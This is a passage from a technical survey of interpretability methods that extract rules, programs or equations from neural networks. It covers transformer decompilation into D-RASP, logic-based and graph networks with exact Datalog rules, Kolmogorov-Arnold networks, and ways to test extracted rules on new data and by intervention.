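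The surviving lines still contain large matrices of learned numbers. The next step tries to replace each matrix with a primitive, a simple pattern from a fixed library. One primitive selects positions where the key equals the query, and another selects the previous position. The primitives for MLPs include one that leaves the input unchanged and one that sets its largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0. If no primitive works well enough, training pushes the matrix entries towards zero and then towards integers to make the pattern easier to see in a heat map. For an MLP without a matching primitive, people look at sample inputs and outputs.

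Primitives replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLPs in the published programs. The pipeline produces the code automatically, but people still have to work out what many of the lines do.

### The 90% criterion

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program's "match accuracy", a form of fidelity, is at least 90%, so the program may differ from the network on up to one input in ten. For tasks with an output sequence, an input counts as a match only if the program and the network predict the same token at every position that matters.

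Success is judged before matrices are replaced with primitives, and two of the published programs fall below the threshold afterwards. Match accuracy drops from 94% to 86% in a program for counting upwards, and from 92% to 80% in one for finding the majority in three interleaved strings. These are exceptions, since the average over all decompiled networks is 95%.

Random samples may also miss rare disagreements. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examined code from transformers trained to be programs and found counterexamples even for code that had scored 100% on sampled tests.

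### Three recovered programs

One of the simplest tasks is to find the most frequent letter in a string. Each input consists of a start marker, the string and a separator, after which the network must give the answer. The recovered program has three lines:

1. Average "token" over all positions so far, with equal weights.
2. Multiply each letter's share by 10,000 to get its logit, and give the special markers no advantage.
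3. Apply softmax to the logits.

The string "obro" has six positions, including the start marker and separator. The letter "o" fills 2/6 of them, while "b" and "r" fill 1/6 each. The logits are about 3,333 for "o" and 1,667 for each of the other two, so softmax gives "o" practically all the probability. The exception for special markers in line 2 matters for a string with a single letter, where the letter and both markers would otherwise tie at 1/3.

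This program came from a network with one layer and four heads, whose full translation has 56 lines. The network whose translation has 16,201,616 lines learned the same task, and pruning reduced it to an equivalent three-line program.

Copying a string without repeated tokens requires two lookups:

1. At each position, select the position just before it.
2. Copy the token found there into a variable, a1, so that every position stores its predecessor.
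3. Select the position whose a1 equals the current token. If the current token is a special marker, select the position whose a1 is the start marker.
4. Copy the token at the selected position into a2.
5. Give the token in a2 a high logit, unless it is a special marker.
6. Give the end marker a small constant advantage.
7. Add the logits and apply softmax.

For the string 1 3 4 2, the program works as follows:

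| Current token | Token selected in line 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| separator | 1, which follows the start marker | 1 |
| 1 | 3, which follows 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4, which follows 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2, which follows 4 | 2 |
| 2 | separator, which follows 2 | end marker |

In the last row, line 5 ignores the separator because it is a special marker, so the small advantage from line 6 decides the output. The task excludes repeated tokens because they could make line 3 select more than one token. In the string 1 3 1 4, for example, it would select both 3 and 4, since each follows a 1. Other researchers had already found the same pair of lookups in language models, where it is known as an induction head.

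The third example involves brackets nested at most four deep. The network must predict which symbols may come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. Unlike an automaton, the transformer keeps no running count of the depth, and aggregation gives it proportions instead of totals. But the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share serves as the unit. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the opening brackets' share is 2/4, the closing brackets' share is 1/4 and the start marker's share is 1/4. The difference between the two bracket shares equals the start marker's share, so the depth is 1. An opening bracket is allowed if this difference is less than four times the start marker's share, a closing bracket is allowed if it is positive, and the string may end if it is zero. No primitive matched the MLP that makes this comparison, so Huang and colleagues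 inferred its rule from sample inputs and outputs.

### Which networks could be decompiled

The study aimed to test the conjecture that if a short RASP program can solve a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also solve it on longer ones, which is called length generalisation. Earlier work had shown that transformers can carry out such programs, but not that trained ones do.

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. For each task, they tried 108 combinations of settings and kept the network that generalised best, along with some others for comparison. They measured match accuracy on inputs of up to 150 tokens.

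| Type of task | Best network generalised? | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | no | 3 | 0 |

The eight algorithmic successes were finding the most frequent letter, two versions of finding the majority bit, sorting, counting, and three versions of copying. The three failures were parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols. The recurrent networks in the previous section did well on parity and addition. The best transformer for parity was 94% accurate on training lengths and 63% accurate on the longest inputs, where guessing would get about 50%. The best transformer for addition got only half of the short inputs right, so there was hardly a correct algorithm to extract.

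Some of the nine successes with formal languages were very easy. Three of the programs use no attention. One is for strings made up only of 1s and always gives the same output, which is that either another 1 or the end of the string can come next.

Comparing networks trained on the same task gives better evidence for the link, because it rules out differences in task difficulty. Three networks learned to copy strings in reverse, and all were perfectly accurate on strings of the lengths seen in training. Two were more than 99% accurate on the longest inputs, and both could be decompiled. The third was 0% accurate on those inputs, and its decompilation failed.

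Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random starting point. The table shows how many networks generalised and how many could be decompiled. The last two columns give the number of distinct networks left after pruning and the number of distinct programs they produced.

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different pruned networks | Different programs |
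|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Majority, three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying in reverse, no repeated tokens | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Bakalova (2026) writes that models which do not generalise to longer inputs "cannot be decompiled". This is too strong, since the table shows that at least three of these 80 networks failed to generalise but still yielded programs. At least three others generalised but did not yield programs. Still, networks that generalised were clearly more likely to yield programs.

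The last two columns also support the method. Seven networks with different connections gave the same program for finding the most frequent letter, because D-RASP does not record which head or layer performs an operation. This suggests that the program captures an algorithm the networks share.

Networks can also change their algorithm after learning the task. One network copied strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice. After 3,300 training steps, its program compared the current and previous tokens separately and added the two scores. Later in training, the network used an MLP to combine three neighbouring tokens into one variable with thousands of entries. Its accuracy on the longest inputs was between 99% and 100% at both points.

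Most earlier checkpoints could not be decompiled. After 1,400 steps, the network for copying without repeats was 99.9% accurate on training lengths and 81% accurate on the longest inputs, but it failed the 90% criterion. In van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent networks, a compact automaton likewise appeared only around the time training error reached zero.

### No short program, or none found?

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks. They think a network that does not generalise probably relies on a tangle of heuristics, so there is no short program to find. The method may also have missed a short program that does exist.

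Several results support their view. Most of the failed networks remained densely connected after pruning even when Huang and colleagues kept the original layer normalisation, so the fixed multipliers were not the only obstacle. Theory also predicted one of the failures, which involved a formal language where a string is valid only if the most recent symbol other than 2 is a 0. C-RASP, an earlier dialect built around counting, cannot express this language. The network was right on every test string, but Huang and colleagues suspect that their tests were too easy.

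The results for bracket languages suggest the opposite. The method decompiled networks for nesting depths of 2, 4 and 12, but failed for depth 3, even though that network was 100% accurate at every length tested. The task clearly has a short program, since the depth-4 program would solve it with a different limit. The method failed because fixed multipliers could not replace the network's layer normalisation. The network may use the division in layer normalisation as part of its computation, in which case a language with a division step might describe it briefly.

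The method failed at the same step on the other four languages that it couldn't decompile even though networks had learned them perfectly. One was "no three 0s in a row", which requires checking only the last three symbols. Huang and colleagues defend their assumption by saying it tends to hold for networks that generalise, so it should exclude only networks without short programs. These five cases make that defence unconvincing for formal languages.

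Another experiment suggests that the choice of test inputs explains some of the failures. Six networks were almost perfect on training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs. To match such a network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, a program has to reproduce its mistakes as well as its correct answers. When Huang and colleagues required a match only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the six, which evidently had short programs for the inputs they handled correctly. The other three still had match accuracies near zero once fixed multipliers replaced their layer normalisation.

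The successes are much stronger evidence than the failures. When a three-line program agrees with a network on 99% of inputs, after interventions have removed everything else, that is good evidence that the network implements that algorithm. A failure shows only that this method could not find a matching program in D-RASP with fixed multipliers.

### Small networks with one task each

All the networks in the study were small, with one, two or four layers, up to four heads per layer, and at most 256 numbers in the residual stream at each position. They also used absolute positions, so each place in the sequence has its own learned list of numbers. Most current language models represent positions differently. Huang and colleagues chose absolute positions mainly because the theory of length generalisation is best developed for them.

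Training each network on a single task is probably the more serious limit. A program extracted from a sorting network has to describe only sorting, but one extracted from a language model would have to cover grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple RASP program could describe a whole language model. They find it plausible that these models contain separate small programs for particular tasks, and cite induction heads as a sign of this, but they did not test the idea.

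*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) takes a more modest approach to real language models. It imitates individual attention heads with short Python programs written by another model. These programs predict which tokens a head attends to, but they don't describe what the network does with the information from those tokens.

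## Which networks are built so that rules can be read exactly?

Decompiling an ordinary transformer can fail because nothing in its training favours weights with a short symbolic description. The alternative is to build the network only from parts that have a symbolic meaning before training, such as logical connectives, Boolean gates or table lookups. The trained weights then directly specify a formula, a circuit or a program. But such a network can learn only what its parts can express, and training may not find the best arrangement of them.

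### Łukasiewicz networks

Łukasiewicz logic allows degrees of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Its basic operations are sums with limits:

not x = 1 − x
x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
x or y = min(1, x + y)

A neuron can compute these operations exactly if its activation function changes weighted sums below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose p of its weights are +1, n are −1 and the rest are 0. With a bias of 1 − p, the neuron computes the "and" of its inputs, negating those with a weight of −1. With a bias of n, it computes the "or" of the same inputs, with the same negations.

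*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* gives an example from a network for diagnosing heart disease, with all measurements scaled to the range from 0 to 1:

n1 = 1 − blood pressure − ST depression − blocked vessels (cut off at 0 and 1)

Here p = 0 and the bias is 1, so the neuron means "blood pressure is not high, and there is no ST depression (a warning sign on an electrocardiogram), and no vessels are blocked". For a patient with a value of 0.27 for blood pressure and 0 for the other two inputs, this statement is 0.73 true. A second neuron means "maximum heart rate is high, and no vessels are blocked, and chest pain is not of the asymptomatic type", which is 0.79 true for the same patient. The output neuron means "not the first and not the second". Its value is 1 − 0.73 − 0.79 = −0.52, which is cut off at 0, so the network classifies the patient as healthy.

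This "and" is stricter than the everyday word. If each of three conditions is 0.7 true, their conjunction is only 0.1 true. A doctor who read the formula as ordinary English would misjudge patients who only partly meet the conditions.

Integer weights aren't enough to make a neuron easy to read. The neuron x + y + z − 1, again with limits of 0 and 1, has a bias between the −2 needed for "and" and the 0 needed for "or". On Boolean inputs it means "at least two of the three". A theorem by McNaughton guarantees that an exact formula exists for any such neuron. Here it is "(x and y) or ((x or y) and z)", which uses x and y twice. The paper's procedure, however, splits a neuron into a tree of two-input neurons and keeps the closest approximation if no split is exact, so a network with integer weights can still end up with an approximate formula.

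Training is the greater difficulty. The paper compares three ways of pushing weights towards integers. One reached integers in all ten trials on the MONK-3 task but in none on breast-cancer data. The other two always produced integers, but with lower accuracy or with neurons that had to be approximated. The best average accuracy over ten trials on heart disease was 61%, whereas Craven and Shavlik's ordinary network reached 84.5% on heart-disease records. The best average for telling edible from poisonous mushrooms was 67%, although ordinary classifiers do this almost perfectly.

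The paper reports 85% accuracy for the heart-disease formula above. That is hard to reconcile with its main results, in which the same training method scored exactly 60% in all ten trials by giving every patient the same answer.

Only the formula for MONK-3, a task of classifying imaginary robots, needed no approximation. It amounts to "the body is not octagonal and the jacket is not blue", and it is right on 97.2% of the 432 test cases. The formula describes the network exactly, but the network did not learn the second clause of the correct rule, "or the jacket is green and the robot holds a sword". That clause adds exactly 12 cases, which account for the other 2.8%. The paper attributes these errors to incorrect labels, but the standard test set has none.

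### Binarised and logic-gate networks

In a binarised network, every weight and activation is either −1 or +1. If a neuron has N inputs and m of them match the signs of their weights, the weighted sum is m − (N − m) = 2m − N. The neuron is on when this sum plus the bias is at least 0, so it always computes an M-of-N rule. With weights of 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a bias of −1, for example, it computes "at least 3 of {A, B, C, not D}". The weights already form a template, so there is no need to search for the closest one, as Alexander and Mozer had to do for each neuron.

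A binarised network converts to a Boolean circuit of manageable size, because counting matches takes only a modest number of gates. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) used such a conversion to check properties of these networks with standard logic solvers. The conversion is less useful to a human reader, because a rule like "at least 51 of these 100 inputs" is short, but the inputs are usually other neurons with rules of the same kind.

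The restriction also reduces accuracy on hard tasks. When *XNOR-Net* (Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues, 2016) binarised AlexNet, an early image classifier, the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 56.6% to 44.2%. The binarised network still kept some real-valued scaling factors, so it was not a purely Boolean circuit.

Logic-gate networks, which Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues introduced in 2022, are designed as logic circuits from the start. Each neuron has two inputs, fixed at random before training, and must become one of the 16 possible Boolean functions of two inputs. Training needs smooth functions, so for example "a and b" becomes a × b, and "a xor b" becomes a + b − 2ab. Each neuron begins as a weighted mixture of all 16 functions, and training adjusts the weights. After training, the neuron keeps only the function with the largest weight.

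No extraction step is needed after that, because the circuit is exactly the network that people run. However, a later convolutional version used 61 million gates, too many for anyone to read, to reach 86.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Ordinary networks exceed 95% on the same set.

### DIMLP and automaton networks

The Discretized Interpretable Multi Layer Perceptron (DIMLP) is designed to yield rules about single features, such as "age above 60". Each neuron in its first hidden layer receives only one input feature and has a staircase as its activation function. If the staircase for age has steps at 40 and 60, the neuron gives the same output for ages 41 and 59. The steps are therefore known thresholds that divide the input space into boxes, and the network's output is constant within each box.

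Bologna and Hayashi (2017), in *Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks*, note that extracting rules from neural networks is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. For a DIMLP, extraction takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Ten features with 50 steps each give about 10^17 boxes, which is too many to list, so the method uses the training examples to decide which thresholds matter. This makes it fast, but the rules may not be the shortest possible, and rules that match the network on the training examples may not match it in boxes that contain none.

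The rules are also unordered, so each can be read alone, unlike the bathroom rule from the vision transformer. Bologna and Hayashi accept more rules and more conditions in return. They report that the rules' accuracy on thyroid and breast-cancer data compares well with the best published results. The design is less suited to decisions that depend on a weighted sum of features, because the network has to approximate a slanted boundary with many small steps.

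The same idea works for sequences. In *Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata*, Dhayalkar (2025) uses the weights as the transition table of an automaton that moves between states at random. The network is a weighted automaton that computes the probability of being in each state. Suppose a symbol moves state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.1 and state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.2. Starting from (1, 0), the probabilities become (0.9, 0.1) after one such symbol and (0.83, 0.17) after two. Training keeps each row of a symbol's matrix non-negative with a sum of 1, so anyone can read the transition probabilities directly. Dhayalkar reports that trained networks recovered the behaviour of randomly generated automata exactly. This was a favourable test because the network had the same form as the system that produced its data.

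### Message passing in graph networks

Graph networks provide the strongest results on exact extraction from networks of a practical kind. They process knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts about entities, such as "Dostoevsky wrote *The Idiot*", and their usual task is to predict missing facts. A graph network keeps a list of numbers, called features, for each entity. Each layer updates the lists by passing messages between related entities:

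new features = σ(b + A × own features + sum over relations of B × combined features of the neighbours)

A and B are weight matrices, b is a list of biases and σ is an activation function such as ReLU. Each relation has its own B. The network can combine the neighbours' features by taking their maximum, sum or mean, and this choice largely determines which rules can describe it.

In an example adapted from *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2022), a network recommends books. A user likes *Crime and Punishment*, and Dostoevsky wrote both that book and *The Idiot*. Each layer of the network takes the maximum over neighbours, where a book and its author are neighbours.

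| Step | *Crime and Punishment* | Dostoevsky | *The Idiot* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: does the user like it? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the network recommends every book with a final value of 1, it follows the rule "if x wrote y1, x wrote y2, and the user likes y1, then recommend y2". It also recommends *Crime and Punishment* itself, and so does the rule, because y1 and y2 may be the same book. Rules of this type belong to a language called Datalog. They use variables in place of named entities, so one rule can apply to entities the network never saw in training.

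### Why monotonic graph networks have exact rules

Tena Cucala and colleagues impose three restrictions. The weights in A and B can't be negative, the network combines neighbours by taking their maximum, and the activation function never falls as its input rises. They call the result a monotonic graph neural network, because adding facts can never remove a prediction.

This makes it easy to check whether a rule is sound. To test the recommendation rule, we replace x, y1 and y2 with invented entities a, b and c, and give the network only the facts that a wrote b, a wrote c and the user likes b. If the network recommends c, this single run proves that the rule is sound for every possible knowledge graph. Any graph to which the rule applies contains a copy of these three facts, and its other facts can only raise the output. Two of the invented entities may correspond to one real entity, but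 this does not lower the output, because the maximum of 1 and 1 is still 1.

The extracted rules are complete because only a finite number of rules are relevant. A network with two layers can use only facts within two steps of an entity. For each feature, the maximum comes from a single neighbour, so a small tree of facts is enough to explain any prediction. Replacing the entities in this tree with variables turns it into a rule. Testing all rules up to the maximum size and keeping the sound ones gives a Datalog program that makes exactly the same predictions as the network.

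Computing the complete program usually requires too much computation, so Tena Cucala and colleagues extracted only rules with one or two conditions. These rules are sound, but the set may be incomplete. It ranged from 22 rules to more than 90,000, depending on the task. Used alone, the short rules were about as precise as the network and found 1.6% fewer of the missing facts on average. Many were sensible, such as "if x is a sibling of y, then y is a sibling of x".

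The restricted networks were 64% to 89% accurate on 12 standard tasks, and on four of these they beat two established systems for learning rules from knowledge graphs. Their errors were mainly failures to predict true facts, rather than predictions of false ones. A network can predict that two entities are related only if it has a node for that pair, and it creates one only if the pair already occurs together in some fact. For example, it can't conclude that Ann is an ancestor of Cy from the facts that Ann is an ancestor of Bob and Bob is an ancestor of Cy. When Tena Cucala and colleagues tested one network only on pairs that already had a known relation, the share of missing facts it found rose from 33% to 74%.

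Many other graph networks avoid this problem with a scoring function, which uses the final features of any two entities to calculate the likelihood of a relation between them. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) adapts several such functions so that increasing a feature's value never lowers the score, which preserves the soundness check.

### Adding up neighbours

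Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* that networks that sum over neighbours also have equivalent Datalog programs, provided that no weight is negative. These networks seem harder to describe because a sum can depend on any number of neighbours, while a rule mentions a fixed number. But if each relevant neighbour adds 0.3 and the threshold is 1, four neighbours reach 1.2 and a fifth can't change the decision. The rule therefore needs only "at least four different neighbours", which Datalog can express if it allows conditions such as "y1 is not y2".

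The proof gives a method for computing the program, but the method is impractical. Even for a two-layer network that takes the maximum, with one relation, two input features and up to four hidden features, the paper's upper bound on the number of possible rule bodies is 4^96, or about 6 × 10^57. Most would be redundant, but there are too many to test one by one.

### High accuracy without a single sound rule

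Most graph networks in use have negative weights. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) studied one of the most popular designs, the R-GCN, in a version that sums over neighbours. They added the consequences of simple rules, such as "if x is related to y by R, then also by S", to existing knowledge graphs. They trained networks on the enlarged graphs and checked which of the planted rules were sound. They also trained networks while setting every negative weight to zero after each training step.

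The last two rows of the table use mixed data, which also contain consequences of rules with a negative condition, such as "R holds and S does not". For these rows, the last column counts only the planted rules without negation.

| Data | Standard accuracy | Sound planted rules | Accuracy without negative weights | Sound planted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, simple rules | 98.9% | 0% | 98.8% | 100% |
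| WordNet, many consequences | 99.7% | 0% | 99.7% | 98% |
| Freebase, simple rules | 92.2% | 0% | 97.5% | 54% |
| WordNet, mixed (simple) | 89.0% | 0% | 66.9% | 52% |
| WordNet, mixed (three conditions) | 83.3% | 0% | 62.7% | 50% |

Morris and colleagues proved that none of the standard networks they trained had any sound rules, planted or not, for any relation. A small negative weight is enough to cause this. Suppose a prediction starts with a score of 1, needs a score of at least 0.5, and loses 0.01 for every neighbour of a certain type. A graph can contain every fact a rule requires and also 51 such neighbours, which lower the score to 0.49. Adding more conditions to the rule doesn't help, because Datalog without negation cannot express that the extra neighbours are absent.

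They conclude that high accuracy is no evidence that a network has learned sound rules. That is right, but soundness is a strict standard. A rule may fail only on graphs unlike any real one and could still describe almost everything the network does in practice, so the results do not rule out high-fidelity rules.

Removing negative weights did not reduce accuracy on most of the data with simple rules, and sometimes improved it, because the restriction suited the task. It reduced accuracy substantially on the mixed data, where the correct answer can depend on a fact being absent. Morris and colleagues also tried a compromise that sets only small weights to zero, until added facts can no longer lower the output for more than a quarter of the relations. With this compromise, accuracy on the first mixed dataset fell from 89.0% to 71.1%, and only 8% of the planted rules without negation became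 sound.

### Averaging neighbours

Mean aggregation is a common default, and it makes exact rules harder to obtain even without negative weights. Morris and Horrocks (2025) proved in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* that such a network can compute "at least half of the neighbours have property U". No formula of first-order logic, which includes Datalog, can express this, so some of these networks have no equivalent Datalog program.

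Few simple rules can be sound. Take the rule "anyone with three colleagues who are professors is a professor". A person could have those three colleagues and 997 others, so the professors' share of the mean would be only 0.003, and adding more colleagues can make it arbitrarily small. A network that still predicts "professor" in every such case must also predict it for anyone who has a colleague. Every sound rule that only requires certain neighbours to exist therefore reduces to one that does not depend on what those neighbours are like.

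Morris and Horrocks found some absurd rules. A network trained on data about a simulated university had the sound rule "everything is a publication". Publications had no incoming links in this data, so the network had to recognise them without any messages. Without negative weights, incoming messages could not lower the publication score of other entities, which probably explains why the rule applied to everything. The networks trained on this data were still 91.5% accurate, compared with 97.1% for the unrestricted version. Accuracy tests had not exposed the mistake, but the ban on negative weights may have helped to cause it.

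Morris and Horrocks can still give a sound rule for each prediction. The rule describes the surrounding facts in detail and limits the number of neighbours, so that extra ones can't dilute the mean. On the university data, these rules averaged 25 conditions, or 11 when the method first searched for a simpler rule. A rule with 25 conditions explains one case but may apply to few others.

### Networks that yield equations

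Scientists often want an equation rather than a rule. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used graph networks whose structure resembles Newtonian mechanics. For each particle, the network computes a message from every other particle, adds up the messages and predicts the particle's acceleration from the total. A penalty during training keeps most message components near zero.

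The few remaining components were combinations of the true forces. Cranmer and colleagues then used symbolic regression, as MIPS does, to find a formula for the messages. This is much easier than finding one for the whole system, because each message depends on only two particles. In simulations with known forces, such as springs and gravity-like attraction, the method recovered the force laws.

They also applied it to clumps of dark matter called halos, predicting how dense each halo's surroundings are. The network's average error was 0.063 on the training data and 0.142 on data outside the training range. The extracted formula's errors were 0.081 and 0.089. The formula predicted unfamiliar halos better than the network did, which is a good result for physics, but it also means the formula doesn't exactly describe what the network computes.

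Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), which Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, build the equation into the network. Each connection carries a function of one variable, stored as an adjustable curve, and the neurons only add. Multiplication is possible because

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2

which needs only additions and squares. After training, the user removes weak connections and replaces each remaining curve with the closest match from a list of familiar functions, such as squares, sines and exponentials. The network then becomes an ordinary equation.

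The replacement is exact only if the curve has that form. Between 0 and 0.5, for example, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.0003, so either could replace a curve fitted to data in this range with almost no loss of fidelity. Outside the range, the choice can greatly change the equation's predictions. At x = 5, sin x is about −0.96 and x − x³/6 is about −15.8.

KANs also usually took about ten times as long to train as ordinary networks with the same number of parameters, according to Liu and colleagues. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison*, compared the two types when matched for size or computation. Ordinary networks generally did better at image, language and audio tasks, and KANs did better only at fitting formulas. Giving ordinary networks the same kind of adjustable curves removed most of that advantage, so it seems to come from the curves rather than from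 the new architecture.

### Transformers trained for reading

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts the transformer so that it can be converted directly into Python. In a Transformer Program, each component writes to its own place in the residual stream, so the stream is a list of separate variables. An attention head reads one variable as its query and another as its key, and learns which key value to match to each query value. It copies information from a single matching position. Each feed-forward module reads only a few variables, so a lookup table can describe it completely.

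As with logic-gate networks, training starts with mixtures of the possible choices and gradually narrows each mixture to a single choice. The finished Python program performs the same computation as the network, whereas a D-RASP program only had to match its network on most inputs.

Transformer Programs were at least 98% accurate on six of seven algorithmic tasks with very short inputs, such as reversing or sorting a string. On the seventh, listing symbols in order of frequency, they reached only about 76%. Their accuracy fell further behind that of ordinary transformers as inputs grew longer and used more symbols. The restriction limits what an attention head can do, and it is also harder to train a network by choosing among discrete options than by adjusting weights smoothly.

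For natural language, Friedman and colleagues had the network sort words into learned categories, which the program refers to by number. Readers can follow each step but still have to work out what each category means, as they do with the numbered filters of an image network.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took a less strict approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, so a person can trace where its input comes from. The components are still those of an ordinary transformer.

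To find the circuit for a task, the researchers replaced as many neurons as possible with their average activations while keeping performance above a set level. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the resulting circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. This amounts to the rule "close with the mark that opened the string", and interventions on the neurons support it.

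Across the tasks Gao and colleagues tested, such circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar performance. Unlike a Transformer Program, a circuit describes the model only approximately and only on one task, and people have to write the rule themselves. Gao and colleagues could only partly explain more complicated behaviour, such as keeping track of a variable's type.

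Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They also had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

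## How can one tell whether an extracted rule is true of the network?

A rule extracted from an ordinary network is only a hypothesis, unlike a formula read directly from a specially built network. Researchers can test the rule on data they did not use to extract it, intervene on the neurons it mentions, or try to prove that it holds for every input in a region. Each test is more demanding than the last, but even a proof doesn't show that the neurons in the rule cause the output.

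### How Prophecy finds rules

Prophecy, a tool from NASA Ames and its partners, checks rules with both data tests and proof. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse et al., 2019) introduced the method, and *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the current version. The user chooses a layer, usually one near the output, and an output property, such as "the network predicts class 1". Prophecy runs the network on many examples, records which neurons in that layer are on, and trains a decision tree to predict the output property from those records.

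The 2019 paper illustrates this with a tiny network whose first layer has two neurons:

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | 1 |
| (1, −1) | on | off | 1 |
| (1, 0) | on | on | 1 |
| (4, 3) | on | on | 2 |
| (0, 1) | off | on | 2 |

The path "first on, second off" leads only to class 1, so Prophecy keeps it as a rule. The path "both on" leads to both classes, so Prophecy drops it, and no rule then covers the input (1, 0). A rule's support is the number of training examples that satisfy it, which is 2 here. The current version of Prophecy can also use thresholds other than zero, such as "neuron 5 is above 2,202.6".

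### Agreement on new data

Gopinath and colleagues tested rules from a small handwritten-digit network whose last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons. Precision is how often a rule's conclusion is true when its conditions hold. Recall is the share of cases with that conclusion that the rule covers.

| Conclusion | Layer | Support | Precision on test images | Recall on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
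| correctly classified as 2 | 32 neurons | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| correctly classified as 5 | 10 neurons | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% |
| misclassified | 32 neurons | 54 | 80% | 30% |

All three rules were 100% precise on the training images, but only because Prophecy had discarded every tree path that wasn't. On new images, the rule for 2 was wrong about once in every 19 times it applied. That rule constrains 15 of the layer's 32 neurons, a pattern so detailed that it fits less than a fifth of the correctly classified 2s. A rule can therefore be right nearly every time it applies and still leave most of a class unexplained. Adding more rules covers more of the class, but a tree can produce hundreds of rules for one class.

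Low coverage isn't inevitable. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, used a single pattern for each digit, made up of neurons that behave consistently within the class. With a consistency setting of 0.99, the pattern for 2 includes every neuron that is on for at least 99% of the training 2s and every neuron that is off for at least 99% of them. A lower setting admits more neurons, which makes the pattern harder to satisfy:

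| Setting | 2s that fit the pattern, out of 1,032 | Other digits that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 997 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 792 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 261 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 43 | 0 |

Geng and colleagues report that patterns they could verify with a solver covered up to 84% of the test images.

A rule with perfect precision on a sample can still fail in rare cases. If the rule for 5 matched about 700 test images without an error, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.4% (3/700, a standard estimate at 95% confidence). This estimate applies only to images from the same source as the test images. The match accuracy of D-RASP programs can also miss rare failures.

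Test data can also expose rules that fit noise. Gopinath and colleagues applied Prophecy to the vision-language model CLIP to find rules that predict when it correctly tells cars from trucks. They used 400 images that CLIP had classified correctly and 97 that it had misclassified, and recorded 263,168 activations for each image. One rule for correct classification had a precision of 100% on the training images and 67.0% on the test images. But CLIP had classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly, so picking images at random would have given a precision of 67.1% on average.

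This rule had no predictive value on the test images, although the paper describes such rules as showing potential. With hundreds of thousands of activations and about 350 training images, a decision tree can easily find neurons that separate the two groups by chance.

### Intervention

Prophecy's decision tree selects neurons that predict the output, whether or not they affect it, so a rule that holds on new data may still include neurons that have no causal role. Researchers can test for causation with an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on one input, replace an activation with its value from another input, and check whether the output changes as the rule predicts.

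Intervention, like testing on new data, checks a rule only on the cases tried. For example, the XOR network computes y = h1 − 2·h2, and the rule is "yes exactly when h1 is on and h2 is off". On the input (1, 0), h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the output is "yes". Replacing h2 with its value from (1, 1), which is 1, gives y = −1, so the output becomes "no", as the rule predicts. Every other swap between Boolean inputs also agrees with the rule, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, yet the rule fails on the input (0.1, 0.2).

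Intervening on one neuron at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose a third neuron, h3, always has the same value as h2, and the output is now y = h1 − 2·h2 − 2·h3. At (1, 1), y is −2. Setting h2 or h3 alone to 0 raises y only to 0, so the answer is still "no" and each neuron seems irrelevant. Setting both to 0 raises y to 2 and changes the answer to "yes".

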